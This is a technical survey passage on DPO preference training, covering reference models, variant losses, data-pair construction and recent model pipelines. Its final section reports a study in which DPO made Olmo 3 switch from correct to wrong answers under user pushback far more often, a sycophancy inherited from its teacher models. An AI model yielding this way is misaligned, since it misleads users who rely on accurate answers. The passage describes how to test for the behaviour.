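Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at beta 0.1. The pairs consist of the model's own responses, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. If both responses come from the reference model and its log-probabilities are only weakly related to their quality, about half the pairs will violate the condition by chance. The 45.5% is therefore weak evidence that this reference model is badly aligned.

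The figure also depends on the scale of the rewards. The reward difference divided by beta averaged only 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers would prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time. The reward model's scores are probably on a different scale from Bradley-Terry rewards, in which case the calculation understates how much the labels can correct.

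The reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.7. If they follow a normal distribution and three quarters of labellers favour the chosen response in every pair, then by a rough calculation about 37% of pairs violate the condition at beta 0.1, and about 1% at beta 0.01. However, lowering beta also weakens the restraint on the policy.

#### Deliberately worse references

Yang and colleagues then made the reference model worse on purpose. They ran SFT on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, and used the remaining pairs for preference training. They compared DPO with their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which requires a larger margin when the reference model gives the two responses low probability:

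loss = −log σ( β × relative margin − γ × [1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected)] )

As written, the added term would be around 10⁹⁰ for the 300-token response in the first section, so the experiments presumably rescale the probabilities for length. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Data used to corrupt the reference | Pessimistic pairs | DPO | CPO |
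|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO did much better than DPO throughout. During training, DPO also had more pairs than CPO on which the policy had improved on the reference model but still gave the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

These runs can't isolate the effect of the corrupted reference, because training also started from the corrupted model. A bad starting policy would lower the scores even with a perfect reference. The more heavily corrupted runs also had fewer pairs left to train on. To separate the effects of the starting policy and the reference, one could start from the original model and use the corrupted one only as the reference, then do the reverse. DPO has no run with an uncorrupted reference under the same judge. CPO scored 34.0% without corruption, so it also lost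 6 to 10 points.

With ordinary references, CPO's advantage was smaller. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, judged by an older GPT-4 model, was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%.

The same paper tests clipping the reference margin at zero, as Hybrid-DPO does. That version scored 23.9% under GPT-4.1, ten points below CPO. Without a DPO run under the same judge, the result doesn't show whether clipping helped or hurt, but it is a reason not to assume the gains reported for Hybrid-DPO will carry over to every setting.

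### A stronger reference

The reference model can differ from the starting model. In the study that included the beta sweep, Liu and colleagues also trained the SFT versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B (Tulu 2) with stronger models as references. These were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scored 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2 by itself, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 34.40. The table gives the best length-controlled score over several betas.

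| Reference | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The SFT model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the trained model. Mistral 7B gained four points with the Mistral reference but lost slightly with the much stronger Llama model, while Tulu 2 became unusable with the Mistral reference at betas of 0.1 and below. Liu and colleagues suggest that similar architectures or pretraining data make two models compatible. This rule is tentative because it rests on only two trained models and two references, and Tulu 2's gain with the Llama reference, from 10.46 to 11.17, is within the sampling error.

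The reference model and the policy can use different tokenizers. Llama 3 and Llama 2 split text into tokens differently, but the loss uses only the total log-probability of each response, which each model can compute with its own tokenizer.

The best beta was 1 for both successful combinations, about 50 to 100 times larger than with the SFT model as the reference. At large betas the loss has a simple form. Yang and colleagues show that, divided by beta, it approaches

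max(0, reference margin − policy margin)

Training then pushes the policy until its margin matches the reference model's, and stops. When the reference is a copy of the starting model, the policy has almost nothing to learn. When the reference is a better model, the policy learns to separate the responses as widely as that model does.

The Mistral results fit this account. At a beta of 10, where the loss is close to this limit, the score was already 18.74. The best score, 20.25, was almost the same as the reference model's own. Much of the benefit may therefore come from copying the stronger model's preferences rather than from learning more from the labels. If so, a developer with access to the stronger model should compare this method with training on its responses.

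### Updating the reference during training

Trust Region DPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced in April 2024, lets the reference follow the policy. The hard version copies the policy's weights into the reference model every τ steps. The soft version averages the weights of the two models at every step:

new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference

Hard updates solve premature satisfaction in stages by copying the policy into the reference model. In the example with a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, the copy raises the reference margin to −1. The relative margin returns to zero and the weight to one half, so training can push the policy margin above zero. The update also resets the weight to one half for mislabelled pairs and for pairs the policy has already learned.

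Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted instead to stop probability from moving to responses outside the dataset. The DPO loss flattens as the relative margin grows, which they suggest makes an early fall in the chosen response's probability hard to reverse. In a small artificial problem, averaged over 100 runs, DPO made sequences outside the dataset more likely, while both versions of Trust Region DPO made them less likely and raised the probability of the chosen sequences.

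*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a technical guide from June 2026, explains the method differently, saying that the KL penalty grows as the policy improves until it dominates the loss. The DPO loss contains no such growing penalty, as the previous section explained. The guide also describes a compromise between the two versions, which averages the weights only once every fixed number of steps and is available in the open-source training library TRL.

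For Pythia 2.8B, the best settings were an α of 0.5 to 0.6 or a τ of 512. With an α of 0.6 at every step, the reference trails the policy by less than one step, so relative margins stay near zero and every pair keeps a weight close to one half. The loss therefore behaves much like one with a beta close to zero. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, such a loss worked well but collapsed when the learning rate was too high.

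Updating the reference model reportedly raised DPO's win rate on Reddit summaries by 8.4 points with Pythia 6.9B and added 9.5 points on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B. The trained policies moved further from the original SFT model. But in a comparison at the same KL divergence, using Pythia 2.8B and 150 provocative prompts, GPT-4 rated their answers higher than DPO's for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness.

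Yuan and colleagues included Trust Region DPO as a baseline in 2026. It beat DPO by 8 points on Arena-Hard in the setting closest to the original test, and by between 1.0 and 2.8 points in their three other settings.

### Several references

A developer may have several models worth staying close to, such as one that is good at conversation and another at code. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) considers an objective that subtracts a weighted sum of the KL divergences from each reference, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on that add up to 1. It proves that the optimal policy is the same as for a single combined reference:

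π_ref(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^α₁ × π₂(y | x)^α₂ × …

This is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If any reference model gives a response zero probability, the combined probability is also zero. Language models never assign exactly zero, but a low probability from one model still greatly lowers the result. With equal weights, probabilities of 10⁻² and 10⁻¹⁰ combine to 10⁻⁶ before rescaling. An earlier approximation from 2024 used a harmonic mean, which gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the lower probability almost entirely determines the result.

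In DPO, the rescaling factor cancels because it is the same for both responses in a pair, so the combined reference margin is the weighted average of the individual models' margins. If one model has a margin of −3 and the other +1, equal weights give −1. Training code could compute these averages in advance, as it does for a single reference.

Averaging may reduce the number of pessimistic pairs if the models make different mistakes, but it can't help with pairs that they all rank wrongly. The paper's results are mathematical and assume that rewards are bounded and the combined reference covers the relevant policies well enough. They don't show whether two references produce a better language model than one.

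### No reference

Removing the reference model from the DPO loss sets every reference margin to zero, as if the reference gave all responses the same probability. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting loss corresponds to maximising the average reward plus beta times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Only the reward in that objective favours fluent text over random tokens, so the policy is no longer also restrained by a reference model that gives fluent text a higher probability.

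Mistral 7B trained with this loss at its best beta, 100, scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.25 when trained with DPO. Its answers were on average more than twice as long as the DPO model's. Yet it ranked 69.7% of held-out pairs correctly, against 60.5% for the DPO model. As in the beta sweep, more accurate ranking did not lead to better answers, which weakens the case for judging a reference model mainly by its pessimistic pairs.

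Successful methods without a reference model add some other restraint. SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), whose loss appears in the previous section, replaces the reference margin with a target of γ/β that is the same for every pair. It also averages the log-probability over tokens, which removes the advantage that shorter responses have in a total. SimPO still has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, so its stability depends on the learning rate, beta and the length of training.

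Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in the same year, uses SFT as its restraint:

loss = SFT loss on chosen − λ log σ( log [odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)] )

The odds of a response are P / (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If P is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the second term is 0.51λ. The method combines SFT and preference training in one stage, so it needs no separate SFT model. Like other losses with an SFT term, it trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses even when they are poor.

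How these methods compare with DPO depends partly on how well researchers tune DPO. In a setting similar to that of Liu and colleagues, ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2. It beat Zephyr, which used DPO with a beta of 0.1 and scored 13.42, but it did not beat DPO with a beta of 0.01. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, ORPO scored 17.3% on AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 25.1% and SimPO scored 25.9%.

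Yuan and colleagues found a larger advantage for SimPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For "Base", they ran SFT on the pretrained model themselves, and for "Instruct", they started from the official chat model. Hybrid-DPO here includes the stronger reference and the extra margin.

| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
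| DPO | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| Trust Region DPO | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| SimPO | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| Hybrid-DPO | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

All three alternatives beat DPO on every model. SimPO did better than Trust Region DPO with Mistral and slightly worse with Llama 3, so it remains unclear whether updating the reference is better than removing it. Hybrid-DPO had the highest scores, but its reference model had already been trained with SimPO, so it had one more round of preference training than the other methods. Yuan and colleagues tried only two betas and two learning rates for each method and chose between them by validation loss, which was an unreliable guide to answer quality in earlier experiments.

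The gains in conversation mostly did not extend to mathematics. On GSM8K, the official Llama 3 chat model scored 74.8 before preference training, 73.5 after DPO, 71.3 after SimPO and 70.3 after Hybrid-DPO. For the Llama 3 model that started from SFT, DPO raised the score from 50.3 to 54.7, while SimPO barely changed it (50.4) and Hybrid-DPO lowered it to 49.7.

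## DPO as one stage in current training pipelines

Most of the experiments so far ended with DPO. Developers who release models use it as one of several training stages. In 2023 it was the last step in training a language model to converse well. In several recipes from 2025, developers also use it to teach the model mathematics and programming, and to prepare it for reinforcement learning.

### From Zephyr to Tülu 3

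Lambert credits Zephyr, a chat model from October 2023, with starting DPO's wide use. Its developers ran SFT, then DPO on UltraFeedback, and released the result. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) in several rounds of a longer process. In each round, Meta generated many answers to each prompt with the current model, selected the best with a reward model (rejection sampling), ran SFT on those, and then ran DPO.

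The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 in November 2024. It trained the model with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and later open models have kept this order. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tülu 3's preference pairs were made. A pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answered 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the answers, and for each prompt the highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one the rejected response. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. DPO on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0.

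### SmolLM3 and Olmo 3

The developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, built many of their preference pairs with a much simpler method that needed no pool or judge. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Lambert reports that the two teams arrived at this method independently. SmolLM3 had no reinforcement learning stage.

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the fullest public account of what DPO contributes to a recent model. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The DPO stage made one pass over 200,000 pairs for Think and about 260,000 for Instruct. Two Qwen models wrote all the Think pairs and about half the Instruct pairs. For most of the remaining Instruct pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a larger pool of models. The loss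 averages log-probabilities over tokens and uses a beta of 5. This is equivalent to using summed log-probabilities with a beta of 0.025 for a 200-token response, or 0.0005 for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning.

The table gives scores after each stage for the 7-billion-parameter Think model and the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model. AIME is a mathematics competition and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

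| Benchmark | Think 7B: SFT | DPO | RL | Instruct 32B: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced nearly all of the Think model's improvement in programming. It also produced the Instruct model's whole gain on AlpacaEval 2, though reinforcement learning then reversed part of that gain. DPO had a mixed effect on exact instruction-following. Neither model improved on IFEval, but on IFBench, which tests the same skill, the Instruct model rose from 29.7 to 36.3 while the Think model fell from 30.0 to 28.3. The Think model's two-point drop on IFEval is probably real, since scores on that benchmark vary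 by about 0.9 between runs. Reinforcement learning more than made up for that drop, but it did not make up for the Instruct model's loss of about three points on safety.

The Olmo 3 Think 7B model scored lower when it went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning without DPO. Its average on ten benchmarks was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after all three. These are single runs, but DPO alone matched or beat reinforcement learning alone with far less compute. In a typical Olmo 3 reinforcement learning run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, most of it spent waiting for responses and only 125 seconds updating the model.

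### LFM2 and Nemotron

Liquid AI's LFM2 models are small enough to run on phones and laptops. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), their post-training consists of SFT, preference training and model merging, which combines the weights of several candidate models. For each of roughly a million conversations, the SFT model generated five new responses, which were added to the one or two already in the data. Several language models scored all the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the preference pair. When scores tied, the developers favoured the SFT model's own response. About 700,000 conversations remained after filtering.

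The developers also added the chosen responses from other models to the SFT data, so that the policy would be closer to them when preference training began. They used a family of length-normalised losses, including DPO, with a beta of 5 and two passes over the data. The report's main benchmark tables compare the finished models with competing models of similar size, so they don't measure how much the preference stage contributed.

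Nvidia has used DPO for narrower purposes. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes repeated rounds of DPO to improve a model's ability to send requests to outside software such as a database (tool calling). The model attempted office tasks that took several calls, and a program checked whether the database ended up in the right state. Each round used new attempts from the current model.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a very small DPO run to address the model's attempts to call tools when it had none. The run cut the rate of such calls from 1.25% to zero in one test and also improved answer accuracy. DPO is well suited to this fault because it is easy to recognise and can be isolated in a preference pair, where one response calls a tool that doesn't exist and the other works out the answer.

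Post-training in the Nemotron family relies mostly on reinforcement learning. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a white paper on the Nano, Super and Ultra models, attributes their reasoning and tool use to reinforcement learning across many task environments. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash (technical report, January 2026) has no DPO stage. Its developers trained specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distilled them into a single student. The companies behind the strongest closed models mostly don't publish their training recipes, so published reports can't show how common DPO is at the frontier.

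### Finding two responses that differ enough

Better models have made it harder to build useful preference pairs. The Olmo 3 developers updated their OLMo 2 procedure with a newer judge and a stronger pool of models, but the new pairs worked no better than the old ones. They suspected that all the responses were now good, so the judge was choosing between responses of similar quality. The table shows results for a development version of the 7B Instruct model when they deliberately made the rejected responses worse.

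| Preference data | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Pairs made for OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Stronger pool and newer judge | 55.4 |
| Weak models added to the pool | 56.3 |
| Worst response always rejected as well | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs together | 60.4 |

The combination looks clearly best, but about 70% of its lead over the Qwen pairs alone comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The claim that the two kinds of pair complement each other therefore needs a second test.

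Both kinds of pair also teach the model to write longer responses. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For conversation data, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the more concise model did better after reinforcement learning, and its training was steadier. They think a concise model makes better use of the limited response length in that stage.

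Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME scores were still rising. The developers therefore tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate.

### Learning from two weak responses

The Qwen pairs are based on delta learning, Geng and colleagues' term for the idea that the difference between two responses can improve a model even if neither is as good as what the model already writes.

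One simple experiment measured the number of bold headings in each answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both answers left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference and continued far past both examples. This ability to go beyond the examples makes DPO attractive but also risky, because the pairs do not specify where to stop.

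The effect on general ability was much smaller. Geng and colleagues kept only the UltraFeedback responses from models clearly weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

They then tried to match Tülu 3 without strong models. They kept its SFT model and prompts, but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The trained model averaged 63.4, against 63.0 with the original pairs. When GPT-4o compared the responses in each pair, it picked the 3B model's response 80.5% of the time.

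A mathematical result shows why this can work. In logistic regression, each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine similarity α between that direction and the correct one. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's improves the student, given enough dimensions and suitable training settings, if

(α_chosen − α_rejected) × (1 − α_student²) > α_student × s

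where s measures how far the errors that separate the two teachers line up with the student's own errors. Take a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.5 and 0.3. The left-hand side is 0.072, so the student improves as long as s is below 0.09, though both teachers are worse than it is. Between randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space, s is close to zero. A student at 0.95 tolerates an s of only 0.02. Language models learn from much the same text and probably share many errors, so the condition may be harder to meet in practice than the theorem suggests.

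Geng and colleagues also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, the 72B model over the 32B and the 72B over the 14B, made the trained model worse than it was before DPO. In both runs, the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. Their explanation is that both responses were much better than anything the policy wrote, so making the rejected one less likely suppressed good behaviour.

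### When the chosen response decides the result

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model and used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They then varied the chosen and rejected responses one at a time and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

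| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response added over ten points, whereas changing the rejected one made a difference of at most three. Another test kept the chosen responses identical and more than tripled the reward gap by using worse rejected ones, but the win rate rose only from 28.4% to 29.2%. Scores on the other benchmarks changed much less, so the evidence that the chosen response matters more comes mainly from AlpacaEval 2.

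Pan and colleagues also tested mixing the policy's own responses with those of other models, using the policy's responses as the rejected ones. Making them 10% of the data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% did no better. When the chosen responses were poor, the same 10% raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Pan and colleagues derive a formula that helps to settle this. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two sources, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

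π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × [ P_chosen(y | x) / P_rejected(y | x) ]^(1/β)

They conclude from this that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become, and call it unreasonable to expect a policy much better than those responses. But the formula contains only the ratio of the two sources. Suppose responses are poor, fair or good, and beta is 1.

| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
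| Source of rejected responses | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Source of chosen responses | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Optimal policy | 0.095 | 0.476 | 0.429 |

The chosen responses are worse than the reference model's, so imitating them would make the model worse. The optimal policy still writes good responses more often than the reference model or either source of responses, because good responses are twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. Delta learning is therefore consistent with Pan and colleagues' own theory.

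Their data also don't rule it out. In their main table, DPO adds up to 24 points, and it adds 13 when trained on pairs of low over worst responses. The same SFT model reached 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the pairs that Geng and colleagues built from two small Qwen models, close to the 36.5% it reached with the best chosen responses.

The studies differ in how good the chosen responses were compared with the policy. In a related test, Pan and colleagues ran SFT on their best responses and reached 35.8%, so the model could get nearly all of the gain by imitation. Imitation made the models worse in the delta learning experiments and in Olmo 3, where further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered a development model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Better chosen responses bring large gains while the model can still improve by imitating them, but after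 that it can learn only from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

Some disagreement remains. Geng and colleagues find that the quality of chosen responses matters little once it reaches the policy's own level, while Pan and colleagues find that win rates keep rising as quality goes well beyond that level. This may be because they measure performance differently. Pan and colleagues select the best response to each prompt with a reward model, which probably favours some of the same qualities as the AlpacaEval judge, while Geng and colleagues average over 11 benchmarks that mostly test knowledge and reasoning.

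### Checks before and after the stage

The DPO loss can fall while any of several things goes wrong, so a team needs other measurements from before and after the stage.

The average log-probability of the chosen responses is the easiest measure to monitor, since training code already computes it. A steep fall reveals likelihood displacement, and would have flagged the two harmful Qwen pairings. Displacement can be benign, so a fall is a reason to look at the model's answers but doesn't by itself justify discarding the run.

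The team has to sample from the policy to find out whether it has drifted towards responses that no pair contains. The trained model answers a fixed set of prompts, and the average log-ratio of those answers estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. This estimate would distinguish the two policies with equal loss in the earlier three-response example. It needs no labels, but it measures only distance, so someone should also read the samples to catch repetition and padding. The Olmo 3 developers read samples as part of choosing a checkpoint, and preferred models that gave shorter answers but had scored lower on benchmarks.

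Refusal rates need a separate test because safety training with DPO can reduce refusals, as it did for Gemma and Llama. The test should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests. With 400 prompts, the sampling error on a change in the refusal rate is about two percentage points, so more prompts are needed to tell whether a small drop is real.

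The hardest failures to anticipate are changes in behaviour that the preference pairs don't seem to address. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found such a failure in Olmo 3 7B Instruct. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then had the user object in 11 different wordings. The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. After DPO, the rate rose to 32%, and reinforcement learning left it about the same.

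The model's tendency to give in to users who were wrong came from the choice of teachers. Under the same kind of pushback, Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the model learned that difference through DPO along with the useful ones. After training on the Qwen pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped. The cause was not apparent from individual examples in the preference data. Only 4% were conversations with several turns, none showed a model giving in to a user who was wrong, and removing as many as 60,000 suspicious examples made little difference.

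Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Larger models tended to give in more, so some of that correlation may reflect the size gap between the teachers. Six other preference losses raised the student's rate at least as much as DPO did, while SFT on the chosen responses raised it less than half as much. Preference pairs that a judge had picked from a large pool also did less harm.

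A benchmark run on prompts like those in the training data would not have revealed this. A team can catch it by testing for sycophancy and any other behaviour it cares about on conversations unlike those in the preference pairs. It can also run the same tests on the two teacher models before training starts. If the teacher that writes the chosen responses shows a fault much more often than the teacher that writes the rejected ones, the student is likely to pick it up.
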